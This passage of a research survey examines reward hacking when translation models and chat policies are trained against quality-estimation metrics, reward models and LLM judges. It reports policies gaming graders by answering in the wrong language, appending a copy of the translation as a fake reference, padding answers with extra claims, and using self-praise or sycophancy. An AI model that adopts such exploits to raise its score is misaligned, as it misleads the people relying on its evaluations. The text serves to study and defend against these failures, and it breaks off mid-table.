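He et al. suggest that COMET missed the failure because it resembles COMET-QE. They also note that most metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings, but this alone can't explain the difference between COMET and BLEURT, since BLEURT was trained on WMT ratings too. For English to Chinese, Pombal et al. report that CometKiwi correlates at 0.56 with COMET, 0.47 with BLEURT and 0.35 with chrF. These correlations fit the pattern, although they partly reflect real quality.

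### Penalties for length and language

To stop the errors from spreading, He and colleagues changed the reward:

$$r^+(x, y) = \begin{cases} r(x, y) - P & \text{if the length or the language is wrong,} \\ r(x, y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They set $P$ to infinity, so RAFT+ never prefers a flagged translation to an unflagged one, however high its QE score. A language detector checks the translation's language. For length, they divide the number of tokens in the translation by the number in the source, and accept only ratios within the range that covers the most common half of those in the training data. This strict rule would flag about half of the training translations, but it is workable for RAFT, which needs only one acceptable translation among the eight samples.

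With the penalties, the low-resource NLLB model reached 65.9 instead of 41.4, and its COMET score rose to 79.3. RAFT+ improved on the starting model in 11 of the 12 settings. Professional translators compared LLaMA's translations before and after RAFT+ and judged the new translation as good or better in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. Nobody rated the Ukrainian and Czech output, where the penalties mattered most.

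The penalties detect errors indirectly, through a translation's length and language. The whisky advice makes the translation far too long, but an invented detail of two words in a long sentence may not change the length enough to be penalized. He et al. say that hallucinations remain difficult to identify and could still cause overoptimization. They suspect that errors went undetected in the one setting where RAFT+ failed, the high-resource NLLB model trained on UniTE-MUP. Language detection is also unreliable for languages with very little text, so the penalties are weakest where translation systems have the least data.

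The same kind of penalty did not fix every training method. When He and colleagues replaced RAFT with minimum risk training, translation quality fell as the reward rose, and a version with a finite penalty did not converge reliably.

### What ACES had predicted

Unlike the hotel reviews, the main failures He and colleagues saw under COMET-QE could have been predicted from results available in 2022. COMET-QE had failed on about three-quarters of the ACES pairs that tested added text or the wrong language. Amrhein and colleagues found that UniTE's reference-free version failed on 71% of the wrong-language pairs.

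ACES also indicated which held-out metric would better detect output in the wrong language. COMET-22 failed on 66% of the wrong-language pairs, and BLEURT-20 on only 23%. The ACES-Score gives this category a low weight, which is reasonable when people use a metric only to compare systems. But a policy can exploit the weakness unless the reward includes language detection, which He and colleagues added.

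Other weaknesses did not lead to the expected failures. COMET-QE-MQM did no better than chance on DEMETR's unrelated sentences, yet three of the four models trained on it improved under plain RAFT, which would have been very unlikely if most of their output had become unrelated to the source. Chance-level accuracy means the metric had no consistent preference for unrelated sentences, and a competent model seldom samples them, so training may have had little to reinforce. The metric also usually rewards leaving out the final full stop. This exploit would be easy to detect, but He and colleagues don't report how often their models omitted it.

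### A milder experiment without a collapse

Training against COMET-QE does not always ruin a model. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues used it in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2024) to train T5, a modest-sized language model, to translate from English into German and French. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update, and filtered the training data with COMET-QE to make training more stable.

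On a large English-German dataset, PPO raised the COMET-QE score from 42.0 to 44.7. BLEU rose from 35.5 to 36.0, and BLEURT stayed at 75.9. Runs without filtering didn't collapse either, so filtering can't be what prevented collapse.

A better explanation may be that PPO optimized the reward only weakly. When Ramos and colleagues used COMET-QE to choose among 100 candidates from the original model, the COMET-QE score rose to 53.8 and BLEU fell to 31.5. That increase in COMET-QE was more than four times the gain from PPO, so PPO had achieved only a small part of the possible increase in reward. Their models also generated training outputs with beam search, which favors probable text, and each run translated into only one language, so off-target outputs were probably rare. The absence of a collapse shows that COMET-QE can be a useful reward when optimization is weak, but doesn't establish that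 it is safe to optimize more strongly.

### Numbers and names went uncounted

None of these three studies counted wrong numbers or names, the errors that Amrhein and Sennrich found in translations selected with COMET. This omission matters most for the COMET runs of Yan and colleagues, because they look successful. BLEU fell in all six translation directions, by 2.6% to 14.8%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models learned to express the same meaning in different words. That is plausible, but a wrong year also lowers BLEU, and the COMET score may drop too little to reveal the error.

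The human comparison by He and colleagues doesn't show whether training makes errors in numbers and dates more common either, since translators chose the better translation as a whole and did not mark individual errors. A translation can be preferred for its fluency and still contain a wrong date. Counting the wrong numbers in each model's output before and after training would show whether such errors become rarer, as their small penalties predict, or more common as the model adopts wording that the metric prefers.

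## Reinforcement learning of language models with quality-estimation rewards

The off-target failure that He and colleagues saw in small systems appeared again in a larger model trained on a newer metric. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation into languages with very little parallel text, so they used MetricX-24 to score translations from the source alone, without a reference. They turned its predicted error score into a reward between −25 (worst) and 0 (no errors).

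Their main model was LLaMAX3-8B, a version of Llama 3 extended to more than 100 languages. They trained it with GRPO on news sentences in 22 source languages, with 250 sentences for each of 1,016 translation directions and eight sampled translations per sentence. They kept only directions in which the model started with an spBLEU score between 1 and 20, so its translations were mostly poor to begin with. (spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, which makes it usable for languages written without spaces.)

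### The same output for every target language

With MetricX as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. In some translation directions, the model repeated the source sentence.

MetricX takes the source and the translation as input, but not the name of the requested language. At the KL-penalized optimum, the request therefore affects the result only through the starting policy. As the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum for any source becomes the highest-scoring output, whether the user asked for Xhosa or Kannada. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. A fluent sentence in a language that the language model handles well will often score higher than a clumsy translation into one it handles poorly, and they had chosen translation directions in which clumsy translations were common.

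One of their English sources says that Ring's chief executive started the company because he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage. The requested language was Chinese, but MetricX gave −0.66 to an English paraphrase and −3.59 to a Japanese translation. A Chinese version with an invented business plan about attracting customers with doorbells got −3.70, still better than the −5 normally given for a single major error. The example includes no score for a correct Chinese translation, so it doesn't show whether MetricX over-rewards these outputs or only under-penalizes them. The training result is clearer, because outputs in the wrong language could hardly have reached 92% without receiving higher rewards than the available alternatives.

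Earlier tests gave conflicting results on this risk. An older version of MetricX did badly on the wrong-language pairs in ACES, but MetricX-24 passed the small German-Spanish test by Knowles and colleagues. That test used competent translations into a well-supported language, so it didn't compare a poor translation into the right language with a good one into the wrong language, which was the comparison that mattered here.

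### Adding a language check and word alignment

To repair the reward, Liu and colleagues added two terms:

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,} \\ q(x, y) + 20\, F(x, y') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the MetricX score and $F$ measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A language identification program determines which case applies. Since $q$ is never below −25 and $F$ is never negative, an output in the wrong language can't score higher than one in the right language. He et al. had used an infinite penalty for the same purpose.

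To compute $F$, an alignment program represents each token as a vector and pairs source and translation tokens that are similar enough in both directions. If it finds $a$ pairs between $m$ source tokens and $n$ translation tokens, precision is $a/n$, recall is $a/m$, and their F1 score simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2a}{m + n}.$$

If every source token has exactly one counterpart and the policy adds $k$ tokens that match nothing, the reward falls by $20k/(2m + k)$. Adding ten invented tokens to a 20-token sentence lowers the reward by 4 points, while adding two to a 40-token sentence lowers it by about half a point. The term should therefore discourage long additions much more than short ones.

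It also let the policy gain reward by leaving words untranslated, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. The language identification program often missed the resulting mixture of languages, so Liu and colleagues added a detector for mixed-language text and removed the foreign words before computing $F$. This is why the formula contains $y'$ instead of $y$.

The table shows the effect of each addition. The spBLEU and xCOMET scores are averages over 1,414 translation directions, and outputs in the wrong language get the lowest possible xCOMET score.

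| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 | 67.6 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 | 0.07 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

The xCOMET score of 0.07 is probably on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make it 7 on the scale of the other rows. A score of about 7 would make sense if only 7.6% of outputs were in the right language and most of those scored well.

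With the language check, the model's outputs were in the right language but still too long. Training didn't cause the excess length, because the starting model's outputs were even longer. However, spBLEU fell from 17.3 to 13.0 while xCOMET rose. Perhaps a few extremely long outputs raised the starting model's average, whereas the trained model added a little to many translations. The distribution of lengths would show whether this happened, but Liu and colleagues report only averages. In one of their examples, the Spanish translation of a sentence about drug-resistant tuberculosis adds a whole sentence about antibiotics.

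Liu and colleagues set the weight on word alignment to 20 because it gave the highest spBLEU on the validation data. spBLEU rose from 12.9 with no alignment term to 18.3 at a weight of 5 and 19.7 at 20, then fell to 16.7 at 25. xCOMET peaked at 5, but they chose by spBLEU because they suspected that training had inflated the neural metrics. They don't explain the drop at 25, but a policy can also exploit the alignment term if its weight is too high.

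### Did the translations improve?

MetricX was part of the reward, and xCOMET was trained on many of the same human ratings, so neither is an independent check. Another experiment suggests some metric interference. They sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest repaired reward, and fine-tuned the starting model on these. This milder method achieved 70% of the spBLEU gain from reinforcement learning but only 36% of the gains in xCOMET and MetricX. Stronger optimization thus raised the neural scores proportionally more than it raised overlap with the references.

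Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge with access to the reference, raised its average score from 57 to 67 out of 100 after training with the full reward. The judge's score for a wrong-language output was set at the minimum, but the small drop in such outputs can explain only about two of those ten points. Native speakers also compared translations from before and after training, without knowing which was which:

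| Direction | Trained model better | Equal | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

These preferences are good evidence of real improvement in the two directions. They don't show which part of the reward was responsible, because the raters saw no translations from the model trained without word alignment. They also don't show whether individual errors, such as wrong dates, became rarer.

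### A translation that serves as its own reference

In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with only a QE reward. It learned to write its translation, then a line break and a label meaning "Chinese translation:", then the same translation again. By the end of training, it did this every time.

They call this a self-generated reference. MetricX and xCOMET read the reference, when there is one, in the same input as the translation. A translation followed by its own copy therefore resembles a translation followed by an identical reference, and such a match would normally have had a high rating in the metric's training data. MetricX gave one of these doubled outputs −2.91 and xCOMET gave it 90 out of 100, although the translation was poor even apart from the repetition. It turned "USA Gymnastics" into a general American sports association and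 the US Olympic Committee into a sports supervision agency.

Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24 on artificial examples of duplicated text, which seemed to fix this problem. If the small model's reward was MetricX-24, as in the main experiment, the fix covered the kind of duplication in those examples but not the labelled kind that the model learned to produce. Scoring the same translation with and without its copy would show how much the copy increased the reward, but Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

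LLaMAX3-8B and Qwen3-8B didn't learn to repeat the whole answer, and the paper doesn't explain why. One plausible explanation is that larger models rarely do this by accident, so the eight samples seldom included a doubled output and training had little to reinforce. Another is that the larger models had an easier exploit. They could already write fluent text in several languages, and once a wrong-language output scores close to the maximum, adding a copy gains little. In either case, the metric still has the flaw, so a large model that began with a few doubled outputs might learn to produce more of them.

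The repaired reward may not close this gap either. A doubled translation is in the right language, so a language check would not catch it. The alignment threshold is also so low (0.001) that both copies of a word could pair with the same source word, which would raise $F$ instead of lowering it. A direct rule against repetition is safer. *PEGRL*, for example, assigns a total reward of −1 to any output that repeats excessively or does not end properly.

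### Other rewards and their failures

Most other projects from 2025 and 2026 avoided relying on a single QE metric. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu et al., 2025), which dealt with colloquial Chinese subtitles, kept retraining the reward model as the policy changed. *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026) trained models to reason longer about harder sentences and combined two metrics in the reward. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) combined CometKiwi with LaBSE, and the translation system NLLB, which had failed so badly under COMET-QE, did much better. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida et al., 2026) rewarded individual tokens instead of scoring only whole sentences. *The Price of Reasoning* (Jungo and An, 2026) used chrF as the reward for translating Swiss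 legal texts and kept the neural metrics for checking.

| Study | Reward for translation quality | Failure seen or targeted | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | model trained to prefer stronger translations, with predicted BLEU in some runs | invented content | GPT-4o ratings, CometKiwi, BLEU |
| Ye and colleagues | BLEU plus COMET | BLEU falling under COMET or CometKiwi alone | BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi |
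| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues | average of LaBSE and CometKiwi | collapse in Tibetan, suspected hacking in Yoruba | chrF++, COMET-22, BERTScore, human preferences |
| Ramos and colleagues (2026) | xCOMET error spans, weighted by severity | weak feedback from one score per sentence | automatic metrics, human evaluation |
| Jungo and An | chrF | no hacking reported | COMET, METEOR, MetricX |

#### Retraining the reward model

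Li and colleagues began with a fixed reward model. They translated subtitles with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve, and trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to score GPT-4o's versions higher. It reached 99.5% accuracy, but that only showed the two systems were easy to tell apart. During GRPO, the reward kept rising and output lengths looked normal, yet the policy began to add content that wasn't in the source. According to GPT-4o's ratings, the policy's translations first came closer to GPT-4o's in quality and then fell further behind.

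Their remedy treats training as a game between the reward model $r$ and the policy $\pi$:

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{strong}}[r(x, y)].$$

In each round, they retrain the reward model to score the policy's latest outputs below the strong translations, and then train the policy on the new scores. If the policy has learned to invent content, outputs with invented content become examples of what the reward model should score low. But the reward model learns only what separates the policy from the stronger translator. The retraining doesn't teach it to penalize an error that both make, and may teach it to penalize a harmless difference in style.

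On the subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 3.26 in the initial round to 3.68 after the first retraining, then fell to 3.53 after the second. It rated its own translations 4.00. The CometKiwi score rose in every round, so it would not have revealed the late decline. GPT-4o isn't a neutral judge here, since it produced the translations the policy was learning to imitate.

#### Combining scorers

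MT-R1-Zero, a 2025 system by Feng and colleagues, uses a reward that combines BLEU and CometKiwi, according to Garcia-Estrada and colleagues. In Ye and colleagues' tests on eight kinds of text, its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3, compared with 66.3 for their own model of that size. Their score is the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, and both systems had trained on two of the three, so the comparison can't reveal reward hacking that raises these metrics. *GRRM*'s joint scoring helps distinguish similar translations but offers no specific protection against a shared blind spot.

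Garcia-Estrada and colleagues provide evidence that is more independent of the reward. They trained two sizes of NLLB with GRPO on English sentences alone. chrF++, which was not in the reward, improved for all 13 target languages. Raters also compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages. For Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs and the starting model in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, they had no significant preference, although 50 pairs are too few to detect a small preference.

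Garcia-Estrada and colleagues argue that LaBSE protects against fluent text that is unfaithful to the source. This is plausible, because LaBSE detected fully detached hallucinations better than any QE metric in the German-English tests. Its scores also correlate only moderately with CometKiwi's (0.53), so the two don't duplicate each other. But they never trained a model without LaBSE. Their models could also have avoided collapse because training updated only a small set of added weights, or because it covered one target language at a time. Varying the KL weight from 0 to 0.05 barely changed the best results.

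Garcia-Estrada and colleagues report problems in two languages. In a longer run, Tibetan fell from about 23 chrF++ to below 2. They attribute this to the samples' rewards becoming nearly identical, so that GRPO's division by the rewards' standard deviation turned tiny differences into large updates. This is a failure of the training method and could happen even with an accurate metric. For Yoruba, they suspect reward hacking in the larger model because COMET-22 fell by 0.006 while chrF++ rose by 0.12. This evidence is weak because both changes are very small and COMET-22 may not be reliable for Yoruba.

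*SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues) has the policy judge its own translations. This removes the need for an external reward model, but a policy that misinterprets a sentence when translating it may misinterpret it again when judging the translation.

#### Rewarding individual tokens

When a sentence gets only one score, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in it. A wrong year in a 30-token translation may lower the score slightly, but the year and the 29 correct tokens still get the same advantage. Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead use the error spans that xCOMET marks, so a token inside a serious error gets its own penalty. They found that this improved translations over sentence-level rewards in both automatic and human evaluation, and made training more stable.

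They cite the steady rise in average reward as evidence of stability, but reward also rises steadily while a policy exploits a metric. The human evaluation is more convincing. Token-level rewards should help most with errors that xCOMET detects but penalizes too lightly at the sentence level. They can't help when xCOMET marks no error, as with some of the added phrases it missed in earlier tests. Omissions are also hard to penalize this way, because the missing words have no tokens in the translation.

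### Does a fall in BLEU show hacking?

Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both saw BLEU fall while a COMET-family score rose. Li and colleagues interpret this as the policy exploring other ways to express the meaning, but Ye and colleagues call it reward hacking and blame vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. Yet Ye and colleagues also write, in the caption to their training curves, that translation quality improved under every reward they tried.

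BLEU can't decide between these interpretations, because it doesn't measure meaning. The size of the fall helps in extreme cases. No legitimate paraphrasing could explain a drop from 17.3 to 2.4 spBLEU, as in the MetricX-only run. For moderate drops, it is more informative to add a term that rewards the reference's wording and see what happens to the neural score. Li and colleagues did this on news translation:

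| Training | English–Chinese: BLEU | CometKiwi | Chinese–English: BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 65.4 | 25.6 | 68.6 |
| Preference reward, initial round | 33.3 | 69.6 | 28.3 | 69.9 |
| Preference reward, last round | 30.1 | 71.9 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| Preference reward and predicted BLEU, last round | 39.4 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 73.6 |

Keeping the policy closer to the references raised CometKiwi slightly in both translation directions. If BLEU had dropped because the translations were better but freer, CometKiwi should have fallen instead. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, word alignment raised spBLEU by more than six points and lowered xCOMET by about half a point. In both experiments, the policy could have kept much more of the references' wording with almost no loss in neural score.

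This doesn't prove that the freer translations were wrong, because a policy rewarded for BLEU also learns the vocabulary and conventions of a particular set of references, which raises BLEU without making the meaning more accurate. But Kovacs and colleagues found that selecting with MetricX also lowered chrF and, according to their human ratings, usually made the translations less accurate. A moderate fall in BLEU is therefore a reason to have people check the meaning, even when the neural score rises.

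Jungo and An tested the reverse arrangement, with chrF as the reward and COMET as the evaluation metric. COMET scores on held-out sentences levelled off after about 1,000 to 1,500 training pairs, and they report no late collapse. They don't give the untrained model's score on the same test, so the total gain is unclear. A chrF reward also requires human reference translations, which low-resource languages often lack.

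### Wrong numbers, names and negations

In their main results, Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, and Jungo and An do not count wrong numbers, names or negations after training. The closest evidence is TranslateGemma's trouble translating names from Japanese to English, which its rewards may not have caused.

Without counts, we can only estimate what each reward would do. Word alignment probably does little to penalize wrong numbers, because "1980" in the translation is still the best match for "1970" in the source and the threshold is very low. A dropped "not" leaves one source token unmatched, which lowers the score by about half a point in a 20-token sentence. Whether that is enough to discourage the error depends on how much the other samples differ.

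BLEU should protect numbers better. Take a 20-token translation that matches its reference exactly, and change one number in the middle. This breaks one single-token match, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four, so BLEU falls from 1 to

$$\left(\frac{19}{20} \cdot \frac{17}{19} \cdot \frac{15}{18} \cdot \frac{13}{17}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.86.$$

That deduction of 0.14 is nearly ten times CometKiwi's average deduction of 0.015 for a wrong number in the Greek test. The deduction would usually be smaller for real translations because they match their references less closely, and BLEU deducts just as much for a correct number in a different format. Still, a reward that combines BLEU with CometKiwi should favor correct numbers more strongly than CometKiwi alone.

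Combining LaBSE with CometKiwi could also help because, in the same test, sentence encoders did better on numbers and dates while CometKiwi did better on negation. If that holds elsewhere, a model trained with both as rewards should make fewer number errors than one trained with CometKiwi alone, without making more negation errors.

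## Whether general-purpose reward models share these blind spots

Researchers test chat reward models and LLM judges (language models prompted to judge answers) much as they test translation metrics. They plant a small error in a good answer or reword an answer without changing its meaning.

### One wrong word

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) took correct answers from GPT-4o and added factual errors, which human annotators then confirmed. One correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but one reward model's score fell only from 4.48 to 4.47. With an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

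The wrong word is an under-penalized error, like a wrong number under COMET. If we put these rewards into the odds formula with $\beta = 0.05$, optimization would cut the odds of the short wrong answer relative to the correct answer by only 18%, and would multiply the odds of the longer wrong answer relative to the correct answer by about 37.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also had GPT-4o produce every answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Across chat, math, code and safety questions, the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, preferred the correct answer in 74.7% of pairs with matching styles. It did so in 89.0% of pairs when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, but in only 46.6% when the wrong answer did, which is slightly worse than guessing. A wrong answer can win by being longer and better formatted, much as a flawed translation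 in ACES could win by sharing more words with the reference. Nvidia's much larger reward model, with 340 billion parameters, did no better overall, averaging 69.5% compared with 70.1% for the Skywork model with 8 billion.

Reward models have improved since then. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a scorer can pick the one accurate answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Some of the wrong answers came from models told to make subtle factual errors. The same Skywork model chose correctly 69.9% of the time, and a later one of the same size 84.6%. Among LLM judges, Claude Opus 4 reached 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%, though much stronger models have appeared since.

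These figures may overstate how well reward models detect errors, because Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, which excluded errors that only one of them noticed. Reward models detect off-topic answers more easily, just as most translation metrics detect translations that are fully detached from the source. The later Skywork model ranked the on-topic answer first in 98.4% of cases.

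### Names, negation and degree

Kim and colleagues found that recent translation metrics detect reversed statements more reliably than swapped names. Language models show the same pattern when looking for errors in ordinary text. In *ReFACT* (2025), which plants errors in scientific answers, GPT-4o located 66% of the negations but only 47% of the swapped entities. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 69% and 13%. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash revised answers that contained planted errors. Without a hint, it repaired 75% of the entity swaps and 83% to 85% of the reversals, omissions and inverted causes.

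A swapped name usually leaves a fluent and plausible sentence, so a model has to know the fact to notice the error. But these tests measure whether a model can find or repair an error, not how much it would deduct for one. Negation also remains a problem. When *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated questions, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48% of the time on average.

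Judges can also miss changes of degree. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two LLM judges checked edited reviews for unintended changes. One, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 58% to 68% of the edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, even though it had proposed those edits itself. At most 18% passed both judges, so combining scorers helped here, as it did with translation metrics.

### Rewording an answer

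A reward should also stay about the same when only the wording changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by applying 28 kinds of edit to an earlier benchmark, none of which should change which of two answers is better. All ten scorers (seven trained reward models and three LLM judges) became less accurate, in many cases worse than guessing.

Formatting may be one reason. In the original benchmark's math questions, the final answer was in a LaTeX box in every correct solution and under a heading in every wrong one. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The models had probably learned to treat the box as a sign of correctness, much as COMET learned to favor translations tagged with a later year.

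Huang and Baldwin found similar oversensitivity in translation metrics. A policy can exploit it in a reward model by shifting toward the favored wording, which raises the reward without improving the answers.

As a remedy, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On difficult chat questions, this reduced the accuracy lost to the edits from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. When they used the model to select answers or in training, an LLM judge preferred the resulting answers to those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases.

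The remedy also lowered accuracy on the unedited questions from 70.6% to 66.4%. This may be because a one-word factual error looks a lot like a paraphrase, so a model trained to ignore paraphrases may also ignore some errors. Running the new model on RM-Bench's same-style pairs would test this. Amrhein and Sennrich found a similar trade-off when making COMET more sensitive to numbers also weakened its penalty for copied text.

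### What policies learned to exploit

Benchmarks can only suggest what a policy will do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed policies through training on medical and science questions:

1. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." An LLM judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share.
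2. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).
3. Every 25 iterations, a panel of three outside judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubric to the same answers.
4. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous check, they counted the share that all three panel members rejected.

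With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277, the same rise and partial fall that Gao and colleagues described.

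The weak judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated claims as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The first two resemble omissions that a metric fails to penalize. The proportions barely changed during training or between judges, so the judge's early mistakes were a good guide to the kinds that later multiplied. With BLEURT, no early mistakes pointed to the later hotel reviews. The three groups are broad, and a language model wrote the descriptions they are based on.

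#### Length and extra claims

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. On medical questions, the panel preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
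| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose too. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Satisfying more of the "contain something" criteria was not associated with a higher share of incorrect claims, so the policy may have just made more claims, each with some chance of being wrong.

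Something similar happened under COMET-QE, where a heading about whisky gained five pieces of invented advice. The comparison without a rubric has its own bias, because Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to penalize padding and count false claims. They also trained each policy only once, and no human raters compared the answers.

Checking facts doesn't remove the incentive to add text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward based on how many of an answer's claims are supported. The reward rises with the number of true claims that don't address the question. In translation, such a claim would be an error despite being true, because it isn't in the source.

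A policy can also increase its reward by sounding confident. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. A plausible fabrication can then receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Selecting translations with a single metric had a similar but milder effect in high-resource languages, where fluency generally improved while accuracy fell.

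#### Text that works with any answer

In chat, self-praise may work like the universal suffixes that Yan and colleagues found in translation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise as a known exploit of rubric training, along with sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and verbosity. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which policies fooled the judge with long evaluations of their own answers. The same kind of self-praise can follow almost any answer, so training on one question can reinforce it for all the others.

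An even simpler exploit would be a short string with no content that a judge accepts as the answer to any question, as BLEURT accepted the hotel review. LLM judges are vulnerable to this in a way that COMET is not, because the answer is part of their prompt and can affect how they follow their instructions. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues included a mild test of this kind, in which both answers in each comparison got the same meaningless phrase repeated five times. Because both answers got the phrase, the test can show whether it changes their ranking but not whether it earns reward.

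#### Flaws that no policy exploited

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes an experiment that gave judges eight known biases. Policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, but never the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. Larger translation models similarly did not exploit MetricX's bias toward repeated answers. A known flaw is therefore a reason to watch for an exploit, but a policy may never learn to use it.

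The review also reports that policies exploited judges of every size when the judges graded without reasoning first. When the judges did reason, the policy's outputs also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. Developers who check a policy with a second language model therefore face the same problem as those who check COMET-selected translations with BLEURT.

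### Translation metrics trained like reward models

Chat reward models can score translations too. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tests this with human-rated translations between English and German or Chinese. Each easy pair contains the best and worst of five translations, and each hard pair contains two of the middle three. GPT-4o averaged 93% on the easy pairs and 72% on the hard ones. Eurus RM 7B, a much smaller reward model, got 91% and 69%. Like the metrics in *In the Blind*, these scorers are much better at recognizing bad translations than at comparing similar ones. The pairs aren't sorted by type of error, so the results don't show whether the scorers missed wrong numbers or something else in the hard pairs.

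*ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) trained a translation metric on pairs of better and worse translations. It used the loss common for chat reward models, plus a margin based on the difference in human ratings. Because that loss depends only on the difference between the two translations' scores, the average score drifted upward to 17. Penalizing scores outside the range from −3 to 3 stopped the drift and raised average accuracy by 7 percentage points.

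With the same encoder as COMET-22, ReMedy agreed with human raters slightly more often. The larger versions, built on Gemma 2, got these $\tau$ values on ACES:

| Metric | Reference | Addition | Omission | Untranslated text | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| ReMedy, 9 billion parameters | yes | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.23 | −0.36 |
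| ReMedy, 2 billion parameters | no | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| ReMedy, 9 billion parameters | no | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Pairwise training doesn't remove the blind spots. Without a reference, the larger ReMedy model ranked only 52% of the wrong-language pairs correctly, and the smaller one did worse than CometKiwi on additions. Model size seems to matter more, but Tan and Monz don't report ACES results for the version that shares COMET's encoder, which would be the fairest test of the training method.

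They also used ReMedy in place of xCOMET to train a 13-billion-parameter translation model. BLEU rose from 28.6 to 29.8 on one test set and from 28.0 to 29.4 on another, and the xCOMET score did not fall. This was an easy test. ReMedy only ranked three existing translations of each source, one of them human, so the policy could not search for text that ReMedy overrates.

#### A metric that explains its score

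Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, trained language models to write a short analysis of a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. The training reward depended on whether the scores of two translations matched the human ranking, with a deduction for scores far from the human ones. They tested the result on outputs that should score close to zero. These are the average scores without a reference:

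| Scorer | Empty output | Copied source | Wrong language | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
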